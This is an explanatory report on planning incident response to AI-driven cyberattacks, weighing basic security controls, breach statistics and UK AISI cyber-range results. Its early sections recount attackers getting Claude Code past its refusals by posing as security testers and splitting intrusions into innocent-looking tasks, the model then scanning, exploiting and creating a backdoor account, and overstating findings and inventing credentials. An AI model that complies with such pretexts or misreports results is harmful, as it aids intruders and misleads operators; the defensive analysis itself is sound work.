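# Planning incident response for AI-driven cyberattacks: what basic security controls stop and what else organisations need

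## What AI-driven attacks, basic controls and incident response are

A cyberattack on an organisation is usually an intrusion, in which someone gets into a computer or account without permission, moves from there into other systems, and steals data or makes systems unusable. Organisations try to prevent intrusions with basic controls, a common minimum set of security measures: prompt patching (installing software makers' fixes), multi-factor authentication (requiring a second proof of identity on top of a password), limited privileges, secure configuration, network segmentation (dividing a network to restrict access between its parts), logging and tested backups. Some intrusions get past these controls, and incident response is the organised work of detecting, containing, investigating and recovering from them.

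Basic controls and incident response both developed to deal with human attackers, who can attend to only a few targets at a time. AI models can now do much of an attacker's work, so anyone who writes or pays for a response plan has to judge how well these practices still work.

### AI-assisted and AI-driven attacks

In an AI-assisted attack, people choose the steps and use a model for parts of the work, such as writing a deceptive email or a piece of code. In an AI-driven attack, a model chooses and carries out most of the steps, while people set goals or approve key moves. The same model can be used for either kind of attack.

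The example of an AI-driven attack used here comes from *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

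The attackers used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write software and run commands, and connected it to ordinary, openly available security-testing programs. Their own software split each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate individually, then gave them to several instances of Claude. Claude's training should have made it refuse, but the attackers got round that by posing as employees of security firms who were testing a client's defences.

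Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to breaking in, authorised the use of stolen passwords to go further into a network, and made the final decision on what data to take. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and gaining a foothold, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. In a database theft, Claude spent two to six hours and the operator spent five to twenty minutes.

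The 80 to 90% figure is Anthropic's estimate of the AI's share of the effort, inferred from the tempo and volume of requests to its own model. It does not measure how often attacks succeeded, and the small human share included the decisions to break in and to take data. Anthropic did not explain why the attackers breached only a handful of the 30 targets. It would help a great deal to know whether the others had better basic controls.

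Claude also frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made data up. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic regarded as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. But models from September 2025 made these errors, and a plan written at the end of 2026 should not assume that attackers' models still make them as often.

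Anthropic caught the campaign because it could see the activity on its own service. Over ten days, it banned the accounts and notified affected organisations. Nobody can do that for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify without the developer's supervision.

### An intrusion stage by stage

Investigators use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, to classify what an attacker did. For planning, four broad stages are enough: initial access, privilege gain, lateral movement, and theft or encryption. Anthropic reported what the model did at most of these stages but not what defences the victims had. The controls named below would ordinarily hinder an attacker, but Anthropic's account does not show that they did, or would have, in these attacks.

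Initial access is the attacker's first foothold on a system or account. It usually comes through a flaw in internet-facing software or a stolen or guessed password. In the 2025 campaign, Claude scanned the targets' systems, in some cases cataloguing hundreds of services, identified weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. Patching closes known flaws, multi-factor authentication blocks most attempts to log in with only a password, and firewalls and the removal of unused software leave an attacker less to scan. But patching cannot stop attacks on a zero-day, a software flaw for which no patch exists when attackers can first use it. Nor does it fix mistakes in a web application that the organisation wrote itself, since no vendor will issue a patch. Anthropic's worked example involved a flaw that lets an outsider make a server send requests on the outsider's behalf. Both vendors' products and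 in-house applications can have this flaw, and Anthropic did not specify which was attacked, so it is unclear whether patching promptly would have stopped the intrusion.

An ordinary account is often of limited use, so the attacker next looks for one with more privileges. Claude did this by querying internal services, extracting authentication certificates from configurations, and working out on its own which credentials opened which systems. Limited privileges are the main obstacle, because malicious software normally runs with the rights of whoever opened it. *Cyber Essentials* (2026), the requirements document of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of an employee, Jody, who opens a malicious attachment while logged in as an administrator. The ransomware inside encrypts all the data on the network, far more than it could have reached from a standard account.

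Lateral movement is an attacker's spread from the first foothold to other systems or accounts. Defenders measure its speed as breakout time, the time from the first foothold to the attacker's first move to another system or to higher privileges. Claude tried stolen credentials against internal databases, software stores and logging systems, and mapped the network as it went, which is repetitive work that people do slowly. Segmentation limits how many systems a given credential can reach. Multi-factor authentication probably helps less here than it does against initial access, because when one program logs in to another with a certificate, there is usually no person to approve a prompt. Logging may help more than it does against a careful human, because the campaign peaked at several operations per second, and a monitoring team that reads its logs has some chance of noticing that pace.

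The last stage is theft, encryption or both. Against one technology company, Claude queried databases, extracted data and sorted it by intelligence value. In a database extraction that Anthropic described step by step, Claude also created a new user account as a way back in. Limiting which data each account can read reduces the loss, and logs help to establish afterwards what was taken. Backups help when an attacker encrypts or deletes data, but not when the attacker steals it. The espionage group had no reason to encrypt or delete anything, so the 2025 case provides no evidence about AI-driven ransomware. Anthropic also found signs that the group handed its access to other teams after the first collection, so a victim that shut out only the AI agents might still have had an intruder.

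### Three official sets of basic controls

Governments and standards bodies have published lists of basic controls that organisations can check themselves against. The UK's Cyber Essentials certification scheme covers five areas: firewalls, secure configuration, security updates, user access and malware protection. According to NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure*, the scheme began in June 2014, soon became a condition of certain government contracts, and issued its 200,000th certificate in 2024.

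Australia's equivalent is the *Essential Eight maturity model* (2017) from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, which last updated it in November 2023. The model covers eight controls: patching applications, patching operating systems, multi-factor authentication, restricting administrator privileges, application control (letting only approved programs run), restricting Microsoft Office macros, hardening browsers and similar software, and regular backups. Organisations can implement them at any of three levels of rigour.

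The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US non-profit, publishes a longer catalogue of 153 safeguards in three cumulative groups. The first group contains 56 safeguards, which CIS calls essential cyber hygiene. CIS chose safeguards for this group that a small or medium-sized business can manage with little security expertise and that should "thwart general, non-targeted attacks".

The UK and Australian requirements are specific enough to set side by side.

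| | Cyber Essentials (v3.3) | Essential Eight (Maturity Level One) |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent patches on internet-facing systems | 14 days, for critical or high-risk flaws | 48 hours, if the vendor rates the flaw critical or a working exploit exists |
| Multi-factor authentication | Wherever available, and always for cloud services | Online services that handle sensitive data; other outside services where available |
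| Administrator accounts | Separate, with no email or web browsing | Separate, with their own operating environment and little or no internet access |
| Untrusted software | Anti-malware software or a list of approved applications | A list of approved applications on workstations |
| Firewalls | On every device in scope | Not among the eight |
| Backups | Recommended only | Mandatory, with tests of restoration |

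The first two overlap heavily. Both call for patching quickly, requiring a second authentication factor, keeping administrator accounts separate from daily work, and blocking unapproved programs. CIS's first group includes many of the same measures, broken into smaller steps. All three also depend on an organisation knowing what equipment it has, which is the subject of CIS's first control.

The differences also matter to planners, who should ask which basic controls an organisation has. An organisation can hold a valid Cyber Essentials certificate and have no backups. NCSC also excludes the custom-built parts of web applications from the scheme, and a model that writes its own exploit code might well target those parts. At Maturity Level One, the lowest Australian level, the backup rules stop ordinary accounts from deleting backups but do not stop administrators, so an attacker with administrator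 rights could destroy them. Neither Cyber Essentials nor Maturity Level One requires central logging, internal segmentation or an incident-response plan.

The sets are most alike in the attacker they assume, which ASD describes explicitly. Level One is designed to counter attackers who use widely available techniques and want any victim rather than a particular one. Level Two adds attackers willing to spend more time on a target and on making their tools work. Level Three adds attackers who adapt to a target's particular defences, for example by stealing the tokens that prove a user has already logged in. ASD warns that even Level Three will not stop someone willing and able to invest enough time, money and effort.

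An AI model reduces the time and effort an attack takes. The group behind the 2025 campaign used almost entirely standard tools, and basic controls are meant to stop attacks of that kind. But the model tailored its exploits to each target and tracked several targets separately at the same time. Tailoring used to suggest that an attacker had singled out a victim. Attackers with modest resources therefore seem likely to behave increasingly like those in ASD's second or third level. If so, organisations that chose Level One because they thought nobody would bother to target them have the weakest grounds for their choice.

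On 15 October 2026 ASD launched the ASD Essentials, which it presents as an evolution of the Essential Eight, with separate chapters for enterprise IT, cloud services and operational technology (the systems that run physical equipment). Information Age's *ASD overhauls Essential Eight with new cyber framework* (2026) explains that the new framework gives organisations more freedom in how they reach a given outcome and rates each area of the business separately. The Essential Eight is due to be retired within two years, according to iTnews' *ASD to retire Essential Eight cyber security framework within next two years*. Both frameworks remain available during the transition, and existing regulatory duties still apply. ASD's *Annual Cyber Threat Report 2025-26*, also published in October 2026, describes AI as rapidly transforming the threat but still calls basic practices such as multi-factor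 authentication essential.

### The response cycle and who does what

The usual reference for incident response is SP 800-61 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), now in its third revision. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) defines an "event" as anything observable on a computer system, such as a login attempt. An "incident" is a narrower term for an occurrence that, without lawful authority, actually or imminently endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems, or that breaks or is about to break the law or security rules. The word "imminently" is useful to planners because it lets an organisation declare an incident before any damage is visible.

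The previous revision, from 2012, described incident response as a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review afterwards. Nelson and colleagues argue that this suited its time because incidents were fairly rare and a separate team could usually resolve one in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, and new incidents happen in the meantime.

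Their replacement has six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, which means setting policy, understanding the risks, and putting safeguards (including the basic controls) in place. Detect, Respond and Recover cover the response itself, which means finding and analysing a possible attack, acting on it, and restoring what it damaged. Continuous improvement sits between the two groups, and lessons go back into every function as soon as someone learns them, without waiting for a final review. This is the most important change for AI-driven attacks, because an attacker who can work on many targets in parallel may return before a post-incident report is ready. The revision has little step-by-step instruction because NIST decided that technical detail now changes too often for a fixed document, so an organisation has to write its own procedures or adapt published ones.

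Incident response involves several groups. A monitoring team, often called a security operations centre, watches for signs of intrusion. Many organisations hire an outside company to do this. Incident handlers, who make up the response team, confirm that an incident is real, gather evidence, limit the damage, find the cause and restore operations. They may be staff, contractors or specialists on call. System owners advise on what to restore first, and public-affairs staff deal with the media.

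Management pays for all this and may reserve the most disruptive decisions for itself, such as shutting down or rebuilding a critical service. Waiting for those decisions can delay containment, which means cutting off an intruder's ability to spread or act, for example by isolating a machine or disabling an account. In the 2025 campaign, the attackers' own approvals took minutes, whereas defenders might need half a day to find an executive who can agree to disconnect a server. To avoid this delay, management can approve containment steps in advance so that responders or software may take them at once. These steps are called pre-authorised actions. Nelson and colleagues advise that the response policy should state which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment.

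The same applies to outside firms. Many organisations sign a retainer, a contract that reserves a firm's help in an incident, often with a promised response time. The contract should state what the firm may do without asking first, such as switching off a service to contain an attack. A provider with many customers may spot an attack sooner than any one of them could. It also tends to have privileged access to its customers' systems, so a plan has to cover attackers getting in through the provider.

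Lawyers check plans and supplier contracts before an incident, and during one they advise on privacy law, lawsuits and possible prosecutions. An organisation with cyber insurance should also include its insurer in the plan, although NIST's list of example roles does not mention insurers. Policies commonly require prompt notice, and some pay only for response firms that the insurer has approved, so it is worth checking the policy before signing a retainer with a firm.

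### What a planner has to estimate

ASD says the Essential Eight can help to mitigate the majority of cyber threats but will not mitigate all of them. This is probably right, but "the majority" is too vague for setting a budget. Organisations need to estimate what share of AI-driven attacks the controls stop and at which stage the rest get through. The evidence comes from records of real incidents and from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing human or AI attackers.

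The espionage group used a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time, and the model's developer could cut off the group's access. Planners can roughly estimate how long that kind of supervision will last from the open-weight lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. The Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) has warned that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date in months rather than years, as reported in iTnews' *"Must act now" to counter AI-borne cyber attacks, 'Five Eyes' says*. Any estimate of what the controls stop should therefore include the date it was made.

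The response capacity an organisation needs depends on the volume of attacks as well as skill, because if attempts multiply, controls that fail against even a small share of them will let through many incidents. ASD issued more than 4,400 warnings last year, a rise of 80%, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026). Warnings are an imperfect measure of volume, since an agency can also issue more of them because it has become better at finding threats. Speed matters too. Information Age quotes research by the software company Elastic in which only 14% of Australian firms said they could respond to AI-driven attacks "at machine speed". Elastic sells security products and the firms were rating themselves, so the true figure could be quite different, though firms do not often understate their readiness.

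## Estimating what share of AI-driven attacks basic controls stop

No one seems to have published a measurement of the share of AI-driven attacks that basic controls stop. Officials and security firms often suggest that the share is high, and they are probably right. But the percentages commonly quoted either cover cyberattacks in general or measure something other than attacks stopped. They are still useful for planning if planners know what each one is a percentage of.

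### What a percentage can count

If a supplier claims that its controls stop 99% of attacks, the figure may be a share of attempts. Any server on the internet receives automated scans and password guesses all day, and nearly all of them would fail against a sensibly configured machine, so a high score on attempts is easy to get. The score also rises when attackers send more hopeless attempts, even if the number of intrusions stays the same. Attackers were automating attempts before they used AI. *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, 2026), written by the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, points out that WannaCry spread without human help and infected millions of systems.

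A percentage may instead be a share of techniques, the individual methods in MITRE's catalogue, such as sending a malicious attachment or stealing passwords from a computer's memory. It often gives the same weight to a method attackers use daily as to one they rarely use. An attacker needs only one working method at each stage, so an organisation that blocks 80% of techniques may stop far fewer than 80% of attacks. It could also stop more, if the blocked techniques include one that most attacks need.

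A claim that controls "would have prevented 80% of last year's breaches" covers only attacks that succeeded. Tony Martin-Vegue, a risk specialist, explains the problem in an appendix to the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, the US telecoms company Verizon's study of more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. An attack appears in the data only if it succeeds, somebody notices it, and a sufficiently detailed record reaches Verizon. Ransomware featured in 48% of the breaches, but this does not mean that any particular organisation has a 48% chance of a ransomware attack. Nobody can calculate a block rate from breach records either, because they leave out the attacks that controls blocked.

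The share of losses that controls prevent can differ sharply from the share of breaches they stop. If nine breaches cost $100,000 each and a tenth costs $5 million, controls that stop only the nine smaller ones prevent 90% of the breaches but about 15% of the losses. Data on losses are also patchy for the largest breaches. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* reports that IBM's annual cost study covers 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026, and that none of those breaches exposed more than 115,380 records.

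AI-powered attacks may account for a slightly larger share of losses than of breaches. The security company Field Effect estimates that these attacks make up a quarter of malicious breaches and each cost about $1 million extra. An average breach costs around $6 million, so they would account for roughly 28% of losses. But Field Effect's category includes deepfakes and machine-written phishing emails, so much of it is AI-assisted rather than AI-driven.

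### Claims about AI-driven attacks in particular

Most of these claims come without a number. *Don’t let AI distract from cybersecurity basics, officials and executives warn* (Geller, 2026) reports that Jason Bilnoski, a deputy assistant director in the FBI's cyber division, told a conference in September 2026 that whatever would have prevented yesterday's attacks will also prevent those of the next 18 months. His view deserves some weight because the FBI sees many intrusions, but it is an expert's forecast, and he gave no figures for it.

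Tony Sager of the Center for Internet Security (CIS) takes a similar view of software flaws that AI discovers. In CIS's *Mythos AI*, he argues that even before a patch exists, organisations with solid security programmes "will block or mitigate most realistic attack paths". This is also expert judgement, and Sager's idea of a solid programme goes beyond Cyber Essentials and the lowest Australian level because it includes segmentation and good visibility of the network.

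The 2025 espionage campaign is a poor basis for estimating the share of AI-driven attacks that basic controls stop. IANS Research's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks* (2026) counts four successful intrusions, so about 87% of the roughly 30 targets were not breached. But the group may not have finished with the other targets when Anthropic banned its accounts, and the targets' controls are unknown. The sample is also small, and 26 out of 30 gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 70% to 95%.

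One measured percentage comes from Verizon, which found that fewer than 2.5% of its observations of attackers using AI involved uncommon techniques. This does not mean that existing defences cover the other 97.5%, though people sometimes read it that way. The data came from Anthropic, whose own study explains how they were collected.

### What banned Claude users did with AI

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The team selected these from the accounts banned in that period because it had enough detail about their activity. Anthropic summarised each account's activity, extracted the methods used and matched them to MITRE's catalogue. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. The median account used AI for 16 of them.

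Most of the use was preparation for attacks. Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67%) used Claude to develop malware. About 65% wanted help disguising files or code to evade security software, and 55% wanted help disabling or tampering with that software. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used AI for lateral movement. Gaining privileges, moving laterally, taking data out and doing damage together made up 8.7% of the observations.

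So the study is mainly evidence about AI-assisted attacks. About 80% of the accounts used Claude Code, but that does not show that their users let it run an intrusion. Activity did move towards AI-run intrusions over the year. From the first six months to the second, the use of AI to find accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9%, and its use for phishing (sending deceptive messages) fell by 8.6%. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%.

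Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of that rise. The rating combines the user's intent and skill, the help the model could give, and the actual or potential harm. They specify that it does not predict whether an attack will succeed, so the rise from 33% to 56% does not show that defences stop a smaller share of attacks.

The espionage group shows the limits of counting techniques. It received the maximum score of 100 after using 30 techniques, while several accounts that Anthropic rated low risk used more. It stood out because it built software around Claude to run one stage after another, and MITRE's catalogue had no entry for this. The count also varies little with skill. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) gives averages of about 16 techniques for the least skilled users and 20 for the most skilled.

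### Where the 2.5% comes from

Verizon's analysis used 793 of these actors, from an earlier version of the data covering eleven months. The median actor used AI for 15 techniques, and a few used it for 40 or 50. (Verizon's web page for the report misprints this median as "15%" of techniques.) To find out whether AI was leading attackers towards unusual methods, Verizon counted how many known malicious programs or attack tools in MITRE's catalogue use each technique. The median was 55. Fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a rare technique, defined as one used by at most one program or tool in the catalogue.

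In Verizon's full report, the 2.5% is a share of 9,897 observations of techniques, not of attacks, attackers or pieces of malware. An actor who asked for help with 15 techniques could account for 15 of those observations. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) describes the figure as a share of "AI-assisted malware observations", which sounds like a count of malicious programs, while TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* describes it as a share of AI-assisted actions.

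If 2.5% of observations were of rare techniques, spread evenly among attackers who used 15 techniques each, about a third of the attackers would have used at least one rare technique. The real share of attackers is probably lower, because rare techniques are likely to cluster among a few actors, but it could still be well above 2.5%.

The denominator also seems too small. It works out at an average of about 12.5 observations per actor, below the median of 15, even though the actors with 40 or 50 should pull the average up. Verizon probably left out some observations, perhaps those for techniques that software does not perform, such as developing malware. If so, the 2.5% describes only part of what the actors did.

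The exercise also could not have found anything new, because every observation had to fit an existing entry in MITRE's catalogue. Verizon acknowledges that "rare" means uncommon within the catalogue, not novel. It concludes that AI is mainly speeding up and scaling up methods that defenders already know how to detect, which is a more modest claim than the one in retellings. That seems right for the period studied, which ended before Anthropic's more capable Claude Mythos models reached customers. Verizon warned that the assessment might be obsolete by the time it was published.

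### Why a familiar technique may still work

A well-known attack technique can still work, because a control listed in a catalogue protects an organisation only if it is in place on that organisation's network. Guessing passwords and exploiting flaws that already have patches are among the most familiar techniques, and attackers still use both because many organisations have not blocked them.

Attackers can also change a familiar method until it gets through. Sophos (2026), a security company, describes an operator whose AI agents built nearly 80 software modules and more than 70 ways of evading detection. The agents recorded every result and used it to improve the next round. The methods were not new, but the agents did in days what would have taken people weeks. The operator later used the results to deploy ransomware and steal data. In a study like Verizon's, most of that activity would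 probably count as common techniques.

More than half of the accounts in Anthropic's study were used to seek help tampering with security software, so anti-malware tools seem to be the basic control most exposed to this kind of refinement. Cyber Essentials accepts a list of approved applications instead. This is likely to work better against it because a disguised program would still not be on the list, but it will not stop an attacker who misuses an approved program.

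The study also provides little evidence of whether attacks succeeded. Anthropic could see what people asked Claude to do, and sometimes what happened next, but it did not have records of the victims' defences. A request for help with malware may have led to a dozen intrusions or to a program that never ran. Nobody can calculate a block rate from these data without knowing which attacks succeeded, which failed and something about the controls each victim had.

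The sample includes only attackers whom Anthropic caught. Those who hid well enough to keep their accounts are missing, and so are those who used other companies' models or open-weight ones. It is hard to know which way this biases the results. More careful attackers may be underrepresented, which would make the sample look less dangerous than attackers as a whole. But Anthropic chose accounts with plenty of detail, which probably favours the busiest ones.

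### How attackers get in

Records of real breaches help answer the narrower question of whether basic controls cover the routes that AI-using attackers favour. In Verizon's latest data, attackers got in by exploiting software flaws in 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier, making this the most common route for the first time. Phishing accounted for 16%, stolen or guessed credentials for 13%, and pretexting for 6%. Pretexting means deceiving someone in a live exchange, for example by phoning a help desk and posing as an employee.

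The figure for credential abuse fell from 22% to 13% partly because Verizon counted pretexting separately this year. It would otherwise have been 16%. Attackers also use credentials after they get in, and credential abuse appeared at some point in 39% of breaches. Multi-factor authentication and limited privileges therefore matter in more than 13% of breaches.

The balance is different in the AI data, where 44% of the 837 observations of actors seeking AI help with initial access related to phishing and 32% to exploiting flaws. Again, these are shares of techniques, not of attacks. Verizon notes that phishing's share of breaches has barely moved in recent years and suggests that AI may not be making phishing more successful against organisations. That is plausible, but a steady share is weak evidence for it, because phishing could cause more breaches and still have the same share if breaches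 as a whole increased.

Other datasets rank the routes differently. Phishing was the most common way in among the cases that Cisco Talos (2026), the networking company's security arm, handled in the first quarter of 2026. It accounted for over a third of the cases where responders could identify the route. Talos's data covers the clients who call it, and Verizon's combines records from nearly a hundred contributors, so neither is a random sample. Organisations would be unwise to move money between phishing defences and patching based on one ranking.

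Basic controls help against all of these routes but fully block none of them. Patching comes too late for many flaws. An analysis cited by Verizon found that 29% of the flaws on the US government's list of known exploited flaws came under attack before they were publicly disclosed. An attacker can get around multi-factor authentication with one phone call if a help-desk worker agrees to reset the account's password and second factor. Third parties were involved in 48% of breaches. In many of these, the third party had made a flawed product, which the victim could patch. In others, the attacker broke into a supplier that held the victim's data, and the victim's own controls could do little.

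### General estimates for basic controls

The best-known percentages for basic controls date from before AI-driven attacks were common. They differ widely in method, and only some are measurements.

CIS published the most systematic of the modelled estimates in 2021, in version 2.0 of its Community Defense Model. It listed the MITRE techniques used in several common types of attack and identified which of its safeguards defend against each. CIS estimated that its first group of safeguards covers 78% of the techniques used in ransomware attacks, and that the full catalogue covers 92%. These figures assume that the organisation has implemented the safeguards properly. CIS did not test how often each safeguard works, so the figures don't measure the share of attacks stopped.

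The CIS estimate probably carries over to AI-driven attacks better than most estimates do, because Verizon's data suggest that attackers with AI still mainly use well-known techniques. But this kind of mapping doesn't account for speed or persistence. It gives the same 78% whether an attacker tries a technique once or 500 times with small changes.

Since 2024, the UK government has quoted insurance data showing 92% fewer claims from organisations with the Cyber Essentials controls in place. The data come from real organisations, which makes them more valuable than a model, and claims are closer than attack techniques to what a planner cares about. But organisations choose to get certified, and those that do are likely to be more careful in other ways. Many small UK firms also receive insurance as part of their certification, so the insured certificate holders may be an unusual group. The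 92% probably reflects both the controls and the kind of organisation that adopts them, in unknown proportions. Claims are also a poor indicator of espionage, which the victim may never discover.

Microsoft's Digital Defense Report for 2021 stated that basic security hygiene protects against 98% of attacks, and Microsoft raised the figure to 99% in 2023. Hygiene meant roughly the measures discussed here: multi-factor authentication, limited privileges, up-to-date software, anti-malware tools and data protection. The figure looks more like a rule of thumb than a study result, and it is hard to define a single attack. Microsoft handles enormous numbers of automated password guesses. If these make up most of the total, basic controls could stop 99% of attacks and still often fail against a determined intruder.

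Microsoft has much better evidence on multi-factor authentication. In 2019 it claimed that the measure prevents 99.9% of account compromises. Meyer and colleagues at Microsoft later tested this in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (2023), using a large population of business accounts that had shown suspicious activity. They estimated that it reduced the risk of compromise by 99.2%, and by 98.6% for accounts whose passwords had leaked. These figures cover account takeovers, but not attacks that bypass the login by exploiting a server or stealing the token of someone already logged in.

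Insurers' figures for single controls are far lower. In a 2023 study, Marsh McLennan, an insurance broker, compared clients' answers to security questionnaires with their incident records. Organisations that hardened their systems, for example by removing unneeded services and applying secure settings, were about 5.6 times less likely to have an incident, a reduction of some 82%. Even organisations that used multi-factor authentication for all remote access and administrator accounts were only about 1.4 times less likely to have one, a reduction of about 29%.

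The 99% and 29% figures are compatible because they measure different things. Meyer and colleagues counted compromised accounts, while Marsh McLennan counted organisations with incidents, and an organisation can have an incident through an unpatched server even if every login is secure. The figures can also differ because some organisations apply multi-factor authentication unevenly. In one set of cloud data that Verizon used, 37% of organisations had at least one administrator account without it on a service that hosts their computing infrastructure. Such an organisation might truthfully report on a questionnaire that it uses multi-factor authentication while leaving a powerful account without it.

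General estimates suggest that basic controls, taken together, stop roughly "most attempts, and a large majority of unsophisticated ones". They do not justify a budget that assumes the controls will stop 99% of AI-driven attacks. It is safer for planners to try several values and see whether their decision changes. Tests on simulated networks can narrow the range a little because the defences on those networks are known.

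### Block rates and the number of attempts

The number of successful attacks is the number of attempts multiplied by the share the controls fail to stop. If controls stop 99% of 1,000 attempts, 10 succeed. If attempts triple and the controls still stop 99%, 30 succeed. To keep the total at 10, the controls would have to stop 99.67% of the 3,000 attempts.

Raising the share of attempts stopped by less than one percentage point, from 99% to 99.67%, cuts the share that gets through from one in 100 to one in 300. If attempts multiply by some factor, the failure rate has to fall by the same factor to keep the number of intrusions steady. An organisation that measures the same failure rate as last year may therefore need three times the response capacity if attempts have tripled.

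The number of successful attacks varies widely across values that all sound good:

| Attempts in a year | 90% stopped | 99% stopped | 99.9% stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 3,000 | 300 | 30 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |

An "attempt" here should mean an attack that would have had a fair chance of succeeding against an organisation without the controls. Using the number of scans a firewall logged as the number of attempts, with a block rate from some other source, produces a meaningless estimate.

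A single block rate also doesn't show that an intrusion has several steps. Suppose an attacker has to complete five, and the defences stop each one 60% of the time. The attacker then gets through each step 40% of the time and through all five with a probability of 0.4⁵, or about 1%. A series of mediocre controls can therefore stop about 99% of attempts. But across 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%, so layered controls protect much less well against an attacker who can keep trying.

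That calculation assumes that an attacker who fails must start again from the beginning. An AI agent that fails to gain privileges on a machine may keep its foothold and try another way. If it gets three independent tries at each step, its chance of passing a step rises from 40% to 78%, and its chance of completing all five rises from 1% to about 30%, even though the controls are the same. Noticing the failed tries and cutting the attacker off would lower that chance, which is a reason to spend on logging and containment as well as prevention.

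However, the attempts are not independent. A hundred attempts to exploit the same flaw will all fail if the organisation has patched it. When attempts fail for the same reason, repeating them gains the attacker little, and the 64% figure is too high. A model that reads the error message and tries something different makes its attempts more independent. Sophos's example of agents improving on each failed round shows how an attacker might do this.

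Failures at different steps can also have a common cause. One administrator password used across many machines may let an intruder gain privileges, move between machines, switch off security software and delete backups. Multiplying five separate probabilities then makes the organisation look much safer than it is.

If half of all organisations are well run and stop each step 90% of the time, while the other half stop it only 30% of the time, the average is still 60%. An attempt succeeds about once in 100,000 times at a well-run organisation and about 17% of the time at a poorly run one. The average success rate across both groups is about 8%, eight times what the simple calculation gave. After 100 attempts on each organisation, almost all the poorly run ones have had an intrusion and almost none of the well-run ones have. An organisation picked at random therefore has about a 50% chance of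 an intrusion, lower than the earlier 64%, but hardly any organisation has a chance close to 50%.

So an organisation's group matters more than the average block rate. Martin-Vegue's advice on using Verizon's data can help an organisation judge which group it is in. He regards its own history as the strongest evidence, followed by what outside testers find when they attack it, a comparison of its controls with those that failed in other organisations' breaches, and its ability to detect problems. Compliance with minimum requirements, conversations with similar organisations and insurers' questionnaires rank lower. A clean history should count for less if the organisation has poor logs, since it may have had intrusions that nobody noticed.

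## Checking the controls against simulated and real AI attacks

Breach records leave out the attacks that controls blocked. But people who run simulated networks know which controls are in place and see every attempt, including the failures. The most useful public results come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests what frontier models can do. Reports of real attacks in 2026 are less complete, but they show which weaknesses attackers found.

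### A weakly defended network

AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines, divided into four sections called subnets. The full attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones and describes the goal as stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database. The attacker has to scout the network, steal credentials, move between machines and work out how unfamiliar software operates.

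The model works without human help, using ordinary security-testing tools. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write (not the login tokens that attackers steal). A long run produces more text than the model can take in at once, so the software around it periodically condenses the history.

The model starts the attack already connected to the network, so the range provides no evidence about how often firewalls, phishing defences or multi-factor authentication would have kept the attacker out.

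AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack in The Last Ones. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed 3 of 10 attempts on Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had solved before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, up from the 2 of 10 reported earlier in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

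Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and six with a rate from about 26% to 88%. With samples this small, the increase from three to six is weak evidence of improvement by itself, and the difference between two and three is no evidence. AISI also found that results were still improving when runs reached the 100-million-token limit, so an attacker who used more tokens would probably have done better.

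The network had deliberate weaknesses, no security tools and no defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but could not say how it would do against well-defended ones. In April, it was reasonable to hope that ordinary hardening would make a large difference. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a 30% completion rate would mean the model passed each step about 96% of the time. Controls that cut that success rate to 80% on ten of the steps would reduce full completions to about 5%.

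### A hardened network

AISI has since tested that hope on a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes it as having stronger controls and no planted way in. The US security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and the NCSC helped review its design.

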